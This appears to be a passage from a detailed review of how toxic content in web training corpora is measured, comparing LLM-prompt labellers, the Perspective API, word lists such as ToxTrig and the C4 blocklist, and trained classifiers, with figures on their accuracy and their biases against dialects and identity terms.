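Mendu and colleagues first ran a different, deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million random Common Crawl pages to find candidates for their expert check, and kept about 50,000 with any possible connection to the five harms. They chose most of the 491 test pages from these and added some unrelated ones. The two experts labelled each page independently, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

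The table compares several instruments with the experts' labels. F1 combines precision and recall into one number that is high only when both are high. The first four rows use the same prompt with different language models.

| Instrument | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with GPT-4 Omni | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Prompt with Gemini 2 Flash | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Prompt with Gemma 2 27B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
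| Prompt with R1 (LLaMA 32B) | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Perspective API | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.63 |

With identical instructions, one model found 79% of the toxic pages and another found 3%. The estimated percentage of toxic text therefore depends on the model as well as the written definition, which models may apply very differently. The researchers had tuned the prompt for GPT-4 Omni and expected other models to do worse. They also describe refining the prompt to improve its results on these same 491 pages, so even the best score may be somewhat inflated.

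Perspective's recall is low partly because it defines toxicity differently from the harm scheme. A calm page of vaccine misinformation is toxic under the harm scheme but not rude, so Perspective could miss it while working as intended. But the difference in definition doesn't fully explain the low recall. Mendu and colleagues also used a public OpenAI test set of sexual, hateful, violent and self-harm text, which leaves out misinformation and most illegal activity. Perspective's recall there was still only 0.55, compared with 0.91 for the prompt.

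The prompt did best on sexual content, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87. For hate and violence, the figures were 0.73 and 0.61. Mendu and colleagues attribute the weaker result to news pages that report hateful statements or violent acts without endorsing them. Since C4 and FineWeb contain more news than Common Crawl, their slightly higher hate figures could simply reflect more misclassified news pages.

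None of the prevalence figures are corrected for the prompt's errors, so they are flag rates. If the prompt wrongly flagged one in ten topical pages as toxic, those pages would account for about 1.2 percentage points of FineWeb's 3.9% but only 0.4 points of Common Crawl's 4.1%. Common Crawl would then be clearly more toxic than FineWeb, even though their published figures are almost equal. Toxic pages that the prompt missed would have the opposite effect, lowering the flag rates.

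### Why raters disagree

The experts' labels are also judgements made under a definition. The experts' agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That is high for this field, and an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) suggests that detailed guidelines may be the reason.

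Researchers randomly divided 60 people into three groups of 20 and gave every group the same 200 tweets. The first group said whether they personally felt each tweet was hateful. The second used detailed guidelines to judge whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same judgment with only a short definition. Agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.20 in the first group, 0.78 in the second and 0.15 in the third.

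Raters given the short definition agreed with each other no more than raters asked for their personal opinion. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to fall back on their own views. A one-sentence definition like Perspective's may therefore leave much of the decision to the rater.

Even trained raters often disagree about what is toxic. In *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026), three people per language judged whether Reddit comments might be toxic, with the surrounding conversation in view. Their agreement (kappa) averaged 0.42 across six languages. They also judged whether a toxic comment was merely inappropriate in its wording or carried a toxic meaning. Agreement on that was 0.41, so people have trouble separating profanity from deeper hostility even with instructions.

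Some of this disagreement depends on who the raters are. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, more conservative raters and those who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic, and more likely to give that rating to posts in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans. Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts matched the ratings of people high on the racist-beliefs scale better than those of people low on it, so a classifier's scores can reflect one group's views while appearing neutral.

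*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) compared toxicity judgments from people who belonged to the group a post was about with judgments from people who did not. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of about 6,800 posts. Outsiders generally saw more toxicity, but they saw less in posts about Asian people. Using only members' judgments, or only outsiders', would therefore not shift the count of toxic posts in the same direction for every group.

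Members of a group also disagree with one another. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women raters to judge posts containing slurs that their own communities have reclaimed. Agreement was low, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.06 and 0.21 for the three slurs. Only 21 people took part, without training, so the exact values mean little. Raters agreed only slightly more on which posts to report as hate speech when they imagined that a post's author belonged to their group (alpha of 0.18) than when they imagined an outsider (0.15).

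These studies focus on contentious posts, and disagreement would affect a much smaller share of ordinary web pages. It could still change a corpus estimate substantially. If all raters consider 3% of pages toxic and only some raters consider another 2% toxic, the estimate ranges from 3% to 5%, depending on the raters.

### Whether one definition would be better

*Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) argues for a shared labelling scheme. The researchers examined 18 labelled datasets and found that the same label could have contradictory definitions. In one dataset, only threats and incitement to violence count as hate speech, so a humiliating remark about an ethnic group is labelled offensive language. In several others, the same remark would be hate speech. Researchers can't safely merge such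 datasets or compare classifiers trained on them. Fortuna and colleagues had reached much the same conclusion from six datasets five years earlier.

Their proposed scheme has 17 dimensions in five categories, including the target, intensity and directness of the abuse. A researcher could label a text once and then count it under several definitions. But because the scheme covers only abuse of individuals or groups, it would not count most pornography or health misinformation, which make up a large part of what Mendu and colleagues call toxic.

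The opposing view is that a single label hides real differences between people. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) describes a "perspectivist" approach that keeps each rater's answer instead of reducing them to one. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* offers some practical evidence for this approach, reporting that tuning toxicity classifiers to individual people improved their accuracy by 86% on average. Hartmann and colleagues want the affected communities to help define toxicity, and they want scores to show how much people agree. They favour several instruments with clearly stated purposes over one general toxicity tool.

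Röttger and colleagues think the choice should depend on the purpose. A study of public opinion should collect people's own views, while a company that enforces a content policy needs raters who apply the policy. Estimating a corpus percentage is closer to enforcing a policy, because the percentage has no clear meaning unless every page is judged by the same rule. That favours detailed written guidelines for each estimate. Different studies can still use different guidelines, because a developer worried about racist text needs a different count from one worried about drug instructions.

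Detailed guidelines make raters consistent even when the rule they follow is wrong. Twenty raters told to mark every reclaimed slur as hate speech could agree almost perfectly, though many of the people who use those words would reject the labels.

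## Word lists

Profanity is the only one of the five meanings of "toxic" that depends purely on which words appear in a text, but researchers also use word lists to estimate toxicity in the broad sense.

### Matching whole words

A list-matching program turns the list into a search pattern and runs it over each document. The script that Elazar and colleagues released ignores capitalization and matches a term only as a whole word, with no letter, digit or underscore directly before or after it. The whole-word rule avoids a well-known error, in which a program that matches strings of letters anywhere in a text finds an obscenity inside "Scunthorpe", an English town.

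Under the whole-word rule, a list that contains "idiot" misses "idiots" unless someone also added the plural, and it misses deliberate misspellings such as "id1ot". The rule also treats a hyphen as a word boundary, so a list that contains "sex" wrongly matches "same-sex marriage".

The program also counts a mild swear word as much as a vicious slur, and one match is enough to flag a document of any length. Long documents are therefore more likely to be flagged than short ones in the same style. If each word has a probability *p* of being on the list, independently of the others, a document of *n* words contains at least one listed word with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a 100-word page has a 1% chance of a match, a 1,000-word page about 10%, and a 5,000-word paper about 39%. In real text, swear words cluster in certain documents, which lowers these chances, but longer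 documents are still more likely to be flagged.

### What ToxTrig was for

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues compiled the ToxTrig word list for a 2021 study of bias in toxicity classifiers. Classifiers can learn to treat a swear word or the name of a minority as a sign of toxicity, and then flag harmless posts that contain it. Researchers can use a list of these "triggers" to find posts that contain them and check how a classifier scores those posts.

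In *Negative words can be harmful*, a post on his website, Zhou describes the list's three groups.

| Group | Contents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless identity terms | Neutral words for minorities that often appear in hateful text | "Muslim" |
| Possibly offensive identity terms | Words for minorities that may be hateful, depending on the speaker and context | "queer" |
| General profanity | Possibly offensive words that don't refer to an identity | The swear word in "I f\*\*\*ed up" |

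Counting toxic documents is a new use for this list. Elazar and colleagues treat a match in either of the possibly offensive groups as a sign of toxicity, but the list was originally made to study how classifiers go wrong when they make that inference. In *Toxic Triggers*, Zhou and Sap describe the software version as a way to study how offensive language affects marginalised groups, and they analyse tweets in their usage example.

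Zhou calls word lists "fundamentally problematic" because toxicity depends on context, but he encourages the new use of ToxTrig for analysing corpora of trillions of tokens, where convenience matters. He prefers it to an older list of "bad words" partly because such lists include terms that may no longer be offensive, such as "queer". Yet ToxTrig includes "queer" among its possibly offensive terms. A library's page on queer history would count as toxic under the counting rule that Elazar and colleagues adopted.

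### A list made for a search box

The older list, which Raffel and colleagues used to filter C4, comes from Shutterstock, a company that sells stock photographs. *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012) explains that Shutterstock uses the list to filter search suggestions and recommendations. The company decides whether to include a word by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" It calls the choice subjective and invites anyone to add words. The collection covers 27 languages.

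The test makes sense for a search box. If the list blocks "sex", the search box offers one fewer suggestion, and people can still type the word. Raffel and colleagues instead used the list to filter web pages, and deleted every page that contained a listed word.

Dodge and colleagues give "porn" and "sex", along with slurs, as examples of entries on the word list used to filter C4. They also noticed that T5, the language model for which Raffel and colleagues built C4, has no token for "sex" because its English vocabulary came from the filtered corpus. T5 instead represents the word as "s" followed by "ex".

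### What the C4 blocklist removed

Comparing C4 with Dodge and colleagues' version without the blocklist isolates the blocklist's effect.

| | Documents | Tokens | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the blocklist | 395 million | 198 billion | 501 |
| With the blocklist | 365 million | 156 billion | 427 |
| Removed | 30 million (7.6%) | 42 billion (21%) | 1,400 |

The blocklist removed 7.6% of the documents but 21% of the text. The deleted pages were on average more than three times as long as the ones that stayed. This is expected, because a single match is enough to delete a page and longer pages are more likely to contain one.

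To find out what those pages were about, the team used a program to sort a random sample of 100,000 into 50 clusters by similar vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Some others corresponded to hate speech, but others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The 31% figure shows that most of the deleted pages were outside the pornographic clusters, even though sexual words are a large part of what the list targets. It is not the blocklist's precision, because a largely sexual cluster can include a page of health advice and a cluster about politics can include a racist rant.

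The team then searched for 22 kinds of identity term, such as "Muslim", "women" and "gay", and measured how strongly each was associated with deletion. They used pointwise mutual information, the logarithm of the ratio between how often two things occur together and how often they would by chance. This measure ranks the terms but does not give the percentage of pages lost for each. Terms for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "heterosexual", were the most strongly associated with deletion, much more strongly than terms for race and ethnicity.

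A strong association could mean that many pages using those terms are pornographic. The team therefore read a random sample of 50 deleted pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual. In this small sample, the blocklist was right more often than wrong, but it also deleted many harmless pages. Several of these were about same-sex relationships, including marriage, and the hyphen rule may partly explain why they were deleted.

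Finally, Dodge and colleagues estimated the dialect of each document with a statistical model built from 60 million tweets and US census data.

| Most likely dialect | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| Other English | 7.2% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |

After filtering, African American English made up only 0.07% of C4 and Hispanic-aligned English only 0.09%. These shares imply that the blocklist removed roughly 340,000 documents in the two dialects, about 1% of everything it removed. Still, it removed a third or more of the documents in those dialects.

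The rates are approximate. Weighted by group size, they imply that the blocklist removed about 6.3% of all documents, compared with 7.6% in the corpus totals. The model was also trained on tweets, and it may misclassify slang or profanity on ordinary web pages as a dialect, which would raise the apparent removal rates for some groups. Dialect can also cause errors in classifiers.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using blocklists to filter web corpora. They argue that how offensive a word is depends on who uses it and where, and that people can be hateful or lewd without using any listed word. Their evidence supports the first point much more directly than the second, because they examined the pages the blocklist removed, not the toxic pages it left behind.

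### Measuring a corpus after filtering it

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 pages, of which 60 are toxic. A word list matches 30 of the toxic pages and 45 harmless ones. If the builder deletes all 75 matching pages, the remaining 925 include 30 toxic ones. The share of toxic pages has fallen only from 6% to 3.2%, but the share of pages that match the list has fallen from 7.5% to 0%. A second run of the list would find no matches, regardless of how many toxic pages without listed words remained.

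Elazar and colleagues used the ToxTrig word list to measure toxic text in C4, which had already been filtered with a different blocklist. The share of a filtered corpus that a word list flags therefore depends mainly on how much the list overlaps with the blocklist. Matches per million tokens show this effect more clearly than the share of documents does. OSCAR was not filtered with a blocklist, so it provides a comparison.

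| Corpus | Possibly offensive identity terms | General profanity |
|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | 18.7 | 495 |
| mC4-en | 11.6 | 2.4 |
| C4 | 1.0 | 0.0003 |

C4 has almost no general profanity left, with 47 matches, or one per 3.3 billion tokens. At OSCAR's rate, it would have about 76 million. Identity terms are also much rarer than in OSCAR, but 158,000 matches remain. Elazar and colleagues attribute the leftover matches to differences between the two lists. ToxTrig evidently contains some identity terms that the blocklist lacks, while the two lists overlap almost completely on general profanity.

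In mC4-en, the word list flags 0.15% of documents. The corpus's builders deliberately let through 0.1% of "bad word" documents, but that is a share of the documents containing bad words, not of the whole corpus. If a tenth of the original pages had contained a bad word, the ones let through would make up only about 0.01% of the corpus, so most of the 0.15% must have another source. The most likely source is again terms that are in ToxTrig but not in the blocklist, because identity terms account for 31.4 million of the corpus's 38 million possibly offensive matches. It isn't clear why mC4-en has eleven times as many identity matches per token as C4, but its builders may have used a different version of the blocklist.

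None of these counts covers toxic pages without listed words, which Mendu and colleagues' LLM labeler did find in C4.

### Why so many scientific papers match

The word list flags 17% of the papers in peS2o, or 1.4 million, and seems likely to be flagging harmless ones. The rate is high partly because the papers are long. The median document in peS2o has 4,582 tokens, compared with 634 in OpenWebText and 227 in C4.

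Elazar and colleagues published match counts for ToxTrig's three groups but not for individual terms, so readers can only guess which words match in papers. peS2o contains about 48,000 matches with possibly offensive identity terms. Even if each occurred in a different paper, they would flag only 0.6% of the corpus, so almost all the flagged papers must contain a word from the general profanity group. Papers on queer theory and studies of racism that quote slurs can therefore explain very little of the 17% of papers flagged.

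The ratio between the two groups is also unusual in peS2o, which has 125 matches with general profanity for every match with a possibly offensive identity term, compared with 24 in OpenWebText, 26 in OSCAR and 19 in The Pile. If the matches came from abusive text, or from papers quoting it, the ratio might be roughly the same as on the web. The excess of general terms suggests that some of them have innocent uses in research.

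The flagged papers also contain few matches for their length. They average 4.3 matches each, or about one per 1,250 tokens if they are of typical length for the corpus. The flagged documents in OSCAR average 6.3, or about one per 175 tokens on the same assumption.

Several kinds of innocent match are plausible, though each depends on whether ToxTrig contains the word:

- A common word with a technical use could account for much of the total. "Sex" is on the C4 blocklist, and a great many medical papers report the sex of their participants. "Anal" is an ordinary anatomical term.
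- Surnames such as Dick appear in citations, and a program that ignores capital letters can't distinguish them from the slang word.
- Text extracted from a printed page can keep the hyphens from line endings. If "analysis" becomes "anal-ysis", the whole-word rule finds "anal".

Quoted profanity must also account for some matches. Nozza and Hovy (2023) observe in *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing Scientific Publications* that scientific papers on hate speech cannot avoid rude and harmful examples. But that field is far too small to have produced 1.4 million papers, and word lists miss profanity that authors obscure with asterisks.

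### The case for lists

Anyone with the corpus could check these conjectures by counting the matches for each term, then remove a misleading term and count again. The main advantage of a list is that readers can trace its results to specific terms, whereas a classifier's score usually has no such simple explanation.

Two people who apply the same word list and matching rules to the same text get the same number. An unchanged list also gives comparable figures for corpora built years apart, which helps track how web text changes.

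A fixed word list goes out of date as language changes. According to *List-of-Dirty-Naughty-Obscene-and-Otherwise-Bad-Words_V2*, a third-party extension of Shutterstock's list, nobody maintains the original any more. The new version merges many lists from around the web and has over 50,000 words in 75 languages. It will probably find more offensive words than the original but also produce more false matches, so a percentage based on "the bad words list" means little unless the researcher states the version.

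Low cost is the usual argument for word lists, and how much they save depends on the alternative. On C4, Elazar and colleagues' word list took 3 hours and 15 minutes to run and cost $30.80 in computing time. Their classifier, a fairly simple statistical model, took four minutes longer and cost $31.40. A list would save much more compared with running a large language model on every page.

False matches also matter less in some uses than in others. In a blocklist, a false match deletes a page, and in a prevalence estimate, it inflates the percentage. When a person searches a corpus and reads the results, a false match takes a few seconds to dismiss.

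### An index for searching FineWeb

*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* describes a system for such searches. Earlier researchers lacked the computing power to examine whole corpora, so they used samples. This system uses an index that records which documents contain each word, like the index of a book. Indexing 634 gigabytes of German text took nearly eight hours, but searches can then run without reading the whole corpus.

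The index covers about 1.5 terabytes of FineWeb-2 in four languages. The team also searched three of the 95 snapshots in a version of FineWeb filtered for educational text, looking for terms from Shutterstock's word list, a dictionary of slurs and a list of misinformation phrases generated by ChatGPT.

A user can search for an exact word, a phrase or an approximate spelling. Approximate search can catch misspellings that an ordinary list would miss, but it also returns unrelated words. For example, a search for "climat" can return "climax" as well as "climate". It is also slower. Approximate searches of the German text took 3.5 seconds on average, compared with less than a tenth of a second for phrases, although the report's summary lists search times of under two seconds.

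Hit counts are a poor guide to how common a term is. For German, French and Italian, the average number of hits per search term ranges from about 4,500 to 9,400 across all types of search. The search software, Elasticsearch, normally stops counting at 10,000, so the true numbers for common terms are probably much higher.

The index is more useful for showing how people use a word, because it returns a snippet of text and a web address with each hit. The top results for "Halt die Fresse", a rude German phrase for "shut up", include a page from a joke encyclopedia, a translation example and a mug sold by a rock band's shop. A search for "vaccines cause autism" returns pages that make the claim and pages that refute it, including an article for parents explaining that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine does not cause autism.

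## Classifiers trained on online comments

The classifier that Elazar and colleagues ran on the ten corpora is called profanity-check, and it has more in common with a word list than the name "classifier" suggests. Victor Zhou, in *Building a Better Profanity Detection Library with scikit-learn*, explains that he wrote it because the free tools he could find were either slow or crude. One of them was just a list of 32 words. (He is not the Xuhui Zhou who compiled ToxTrig.)

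### A word list learned from data

Zhou combined the roughly 25,000 tweets that Davidson and colleagues had collected with the Wikipedia comments from Jigsaw's public competition. People had already labelled both sets, and he reduced their labels to two, offensive and not offensive. A tweet counted as offensive if raters had marked it as hate speech or offensive language, and a comment counted if it had any of the Wikipedia labels, such as "toxic" or "threat". The library therefore learned a very broad definition of offensive text.

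PyPI's *Alt-profanity-check*, the page for a maintained version of the library, gives the sentence "go to hell, you scum" a score of 0.76. With Zhou's settings, the calculation has four steps:

1. The program splits the sentence into words, ignoring capitals, punctuation and word order.
2. It discards very common English words, including "go", "to" and "you", but also "not", "no" and "never". It also discards any word that occurred in fewer than about 20 of the training texts. At most, "hell" and "scum" remain.
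3. It multiplies the count of each remaining word by that word's weight and adds up the results. With counts *c* and weights *w*, the total is *b* + *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂, where *b* is a constant.
4. It converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1, and marks the sentence as offensive if the probability is above 0.5.

Zhou used a linear support vector machine, which learns the word weights that separate offensive texts from the others by the widest margin. Words get positive weights if they appear mostly in offensive texts and negative weights if they appear mostly in harmless ones.

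The second step also reduces the sentence "You are not scum, and this is not hell" to "scum" and "hell". The sentence must therefore get the same score of 0.76, although it means nearly the opposite.

Profanity-check covers far more words than ToxTrig, gives each its own weight, and lets harmless words offset offensive ones, but neither tool accounts for how words fit together. The gap between their estimates for C4, 5.75% and 0.01% respectively, therefore reflects the difference between a learned word list and a handmade one. It can't show whether a method that interprets meaning would find more toxic text than one that matches words.

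This also limits what Elazar and colleagues' "subtleties" could be. Profanity-check can flag a page for an insult such as "scum" that a blocklist may lack, but it can't recognise an insult that depends on how ordinary words are combined, and would flag one only by chance. Since the model is essentially a table of weights, anyone could look up which words push pages in C4, or papers in peS2o, over the cut-off. That would be an easy first check on whether the flags are false alarms.

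The library does well on comments like those it was trained on. PyPI lists a precision of 86.1% and a recall of 89.6%, while the 32-word list had a precision of 91.7% but a recall of only 30.8%. These figures and the library's published accuracy imply that about a fifth of the test texts were offensive and that the library wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. If only 1% of texts were offensive and the error rates stayed the same, its precision would fall to about 20%.

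The mix of training texts may cause another kind of error. More than 80% of the tweets were offensive, but if a fifth of all the texts were offensive, only about one in ten of the Wikipedia comments can have been. A harmless word could therefore have gained a positive weight just because it is much more common on Twitter than on Wikipedia.

Zhou warns that the library misses disguised spellings such as "b1tch" because they were too rare in the training texts. According to the PyPI page, the library's output should be treated only as a heuristic.

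### Classifiers that use context

Most newer toxicity classifiers are transformers, neural networks in which the effect of each word depends on the words around it. A transformer can, in principle, give "you are not scum" a lower score than "you scum".

Perspective has used several models. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the one that Jigsaw launched in December 2021 for ten additional languages, while English stayed on an older model. The new model has no fixed vocabulary. It reads text as bytes, the numbers that encode characters, and combines neighbouring bytes into blocks of one to four before passing them to the transformer. This makes it less sensitive to disguised spellings. Replacing letters with look-alikes, such as "4" for "a", lowered the model's performance, but it still did better than the other models tested.

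The team first trained the model to fill in missing parts of text. Half of the text came from the multilingual web corpus mC4 and half from a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, with no passage longer than 512 bytes, about a short paragraph. They then trained the model on 38 million labelled comments, most of them in English.

Perspective is poorly suited to long documents. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. At about four characters per token, 501 characters cover roughly half of the median C4 page, a fifth of the median OpenWebText page and 3% of the median peS2o paper. If the limit already applied in 2020, the 2.1% that Gehman and colleagues reported for OpenWebText mostly reflects the beginnings of its pages. The limit could also partly explain why Perspective missed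 about half of the toxic pages in Mendu and colleagues' test.

Perspective's scores are hard to interpret as well. Jigsaw normalises them against a set of texts that is half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real corpus resembles. Suppose that a score *s* were exactly the probability of toxicity under that even split. In a corpus where a share *π* of texts is toxic, the probability would instead be

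*πs* / (*πs* + (1 − *π*)(1 − *s*)).

If 2% of the corpus is toxic, a text with a score of 0.9 has about a 16% chance of being toxic. A text with a score of 0.5, the cut-off that Gehman and colleagues used, has a 2% chance, the same as a text picked at random.

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative to Perspective. Its developers trained it on comments from three Jigsaw competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". Even a model that can use context may respond mainly to swear words if they were the best predictor of toxic labels in its training data.

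*HateBench* (2025) reports that the version of Detoxify trained only on Wikipedia comments had an F1 score of 0.90 on its training comments and 0.74 on test comments from the same source. The classifier did markedly worse on datasets from other sources.

NVIDIA needed a classifier for web documents because Perspective limits how many requests a user can send, which rules it out for billions of pages. In *Data, Data Everywhere*, Parmar, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2024) describe a model meant to match Perspective's performance. They trained DeBERTaV3, a general-purpose transformer, on 320,000 labelled comments from two Jigsaw competitions rather than on Perspective's scores. On 50,000 Common Crawl documents, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.8 with Perspective's. That is high, but both models were trained on comments labelled for Jigsaw, so they may well make some of the same mistakes.

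### From comments to web pages

Parmar and colleagues also had people label 500 web documents. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic text above a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). NVIDIA's model reached 0.83 and Perspective 0.85. Lees and colleagues had measured an AUC of 0.974 for Perspective on English comments that its users had submitted. So Perspective ranked about 3% of pairs wrongly on comments and 15% on web documents. The comparison is loose because the two tests used different raters and probably different versions of Perspective, but web documents do seem much harder to classify.

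Text length is one likely reason the estimates differ. *BeanCounter* (2024), which documents a corpus of business text, describes the corpus's average sentence, at 54 tokens, as about as long as the texts toxicity classifiers are trained on. The median C4 page is four times that length. Splitting pages into sentences solves the length problem, but a sentence taken from an article may make little sense alone.

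Web pages also differ from comments in genre. People mostly write comments to each other, so words about killing or hatred in a comment may well be a threat or an insult. On a news site, the same words are more often part of a report. NVIDIA's classifier gave high toxicity scores to pages on "sensitive subjects", most of which were news articles on topics such as war and protests. Yet a separate classifier for writing quality ranked this group third of 27 subject areas by share of high-quality pages.

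Quotation causes similar errors. Counterspeech argues against hateful statements and often repeats them, and Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective tends to classify it as hateful.

A classifier can overestimate toxicity even when it is trained on the right genre. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) describes a test of ToxiShield, a transformer trained on discussions among programmers. On 5,000 conversations that people had checked, ToxiShield predicted too much toxicity, often because it flagged an isolated expression of frustration without considering the rest of the discussion.

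### Old spelling and scanning errors

The most striking failures come from historical text. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) worked with Common Corpus, a large collection of public-domain books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. Software converted much of it from scanned pages, introducing many errors. The team ran an existing transformer classifier, trained on modern online text, on a sample and examined the highest-scoring passages.

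A Bible passage about which animals to eat and how to pay tithes scored 0.99. It contains no insults, but the team suspects it scored high because its archaic language was too unlike the training data. A French text about church bells scored 0.97, perhaps because it was full of capital letters and garbled accents. An old newspaper report of a man killing his mother also scored 0.99, although it describes the violence without endorsing it. The team chose these examples for their high scores, so they illustrate the classifier's errors but can't be used to estimate its error rate.

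Filtering with such a classifier could remove a lot of harmless text, and public-domain text is already scarce. The team therefore trained its own classifier, Celadon, which grades a passage from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: racial or origin-based bias, gender or sexuality-based bias, religious bias, ability-based bias, and violence. A passage counts as toxic if its grades add up to 7 or more.

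People labelled only 15 passages, which the team used to choose and prompt a language model, Llama 3.1. The model then labelled two million passages in nine languages, and the team trained Celadon on about 640,000 of them. Celadon can grade 100,000 passages in five minutes on a single graphics processor, while Llama 3.1 takes almost three and a half hours.

On passages held back from training, Celadon gave the same grade as Llama 3.1 between 80% and 98.5% of the time, depending on the category. Arnett and colleagues consider these figures misleading. About 98% of the training passages had a grade of 0 for bias by ability, so a program that always answered 0 would look almost perfect. On a measure that allows for the uneven grades, Celadon's accuracy was between 70% and 75%. This measure still compares Celadon with Llama 3.1 rather than with human readers. Llama 3.1 was very sensitive to any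 description of violence, a fault the team had also found in the older classifier, and Celadon has probably learned some of that sensitivity.

### Identity terms, dialects and hidden hostility

In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak et al., 2021) gives two reasons why classifiers learn such errors from labelled comments. Much online abuse targets minorities, so words for these groups appear unusually often in toxic comments. Raters also tend to be unfamiliar with African-American English and mistake harmless comments written in it for abuse.

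Xu and colleagues used a classifier trained on Jigsaw comments to steer GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, away from toxic text. They then measured the model's perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. Perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities.

They also tried steering GPT-2 with a small language model trained on the same comments. Without steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on white-aligned English. At the strongest setting tested, it was almost 400 times as high. Both experiments measure the bias indirectly, through its effect on another model, but they suggest that the classifiers learned from the comments to flag a dialect and a set of topics along with the abuse.

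Newer models have reduced the problem but not removed it. On a public set of comments, the new Perspective model, after extra training on similar comments, was 94.2% accurate overall and 82.6% accurate for the demographic group on which it did worst. An older model was 92.2% and 56.0% accurate, respectively. Lees and colleagues also tested the new model on about two million sentences built from templates in 12 languages. For the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", one of the AUC scores was 0.5 or lower, which means that a harmless sentence containing the word had at least an even chance of scoring higher than a toxic sentence without it.

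Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also flags reclaimed slurs disproportionately. It receives no information about who is speaking or to whom, so a sentence gets the same score whether it is used in a friendly or a hostile way.

Classifiers also miss hostility expressed in polite words. Lees and colleagues tested several models on covert toxicity, such as small slights without abusive words. Even after training for this task, the best models reached an AUC of only 0.607, not far above guessing. If transformers do this badly, a classifier that only counts words is unlikely to have found much covert hostility in C4.

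A dataset builder can check a classifier for some of these biases before using it. *Dolma* (2024), for instance, checked how often its toxicity classifier flagged comments written in different countries' varieties of English.

Scores also vary between languages. In one test that Hartmann and colleagues cite, Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97. One word is weak evidence about Hindi in general, but at most cut-offs only the English insult would count as toxic. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. Applying one cut-off to every language in a corpus could therefore understate toxicity in some languages and overstate it in others. The developers of Apertus avoided this by setting a separate cut-off for each language.

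### Tests on random samples of tweets

Most tests of these classifiers use collections in which abuse is far more common than it is online. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses a random sample of 240,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022, with 20,000 for each of eight languages and four mainly English-speaking countries. Three trained people labelled every tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average, 0.7% were hateful, and offensive tweets were between 2.5 and 19 times as common as hateful ones.

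The team measured average precision, which is a classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. Random scores would give an average precision roughly equal to the share of hateful tweets. The table shows results for Perspective's score for attacks on identity groups. HateCheck is a set of short test sentences written to cover known difficulties.

| Language | Academic datasets | HateCheck | Random tweets |
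|---|---|---|---|
| French | 40.1% | 96.9% | 37.7% |
| Spanish | 50.9% | 96.0% | 34.1% |
| German | 53.6% | 96.0% | 18.8% |
| Portuguese | 30.9% | 94.6% | 14.5% |
| Indonesian | 65.5% | not covered | 11.1% |
| Arabic | 18.7% | 89.6% | 10.2% |
| English | 58.9% | 95.1% | 10.1% |
| Turkish (not officially supported) | 31.4% | not covered | 6.5% |

Part of the drop is unavoidable, because precision falls when hateful texts are rarer. Only 0.4% of the English tweets were hateful, so Perspective's 10.1% is still about 25 times better than chance. But no cut-off gave the best classifier both precision and recall above 50% for any language or country.

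Classifiers did badly on English even though researchers have more labelled data for it than for any other language. In the study, the amount of data made no clear difference. Performance depended more on whether the existing datasets covered the groups that people attack. Political hatred was common in the English tweets but rare in the English datasets.

Many of the false alarms were offensive tweets that attacked no group. They made up about a third of the 50 highest-scoring tweets in each sample. A broad count of toxic text would include them, so the test understates how well Perspective works for that purpose. Other false alarms would be errors under almost any definition, such as a tweet asking whether a political scientist had really called Ukrainians "subhumans".

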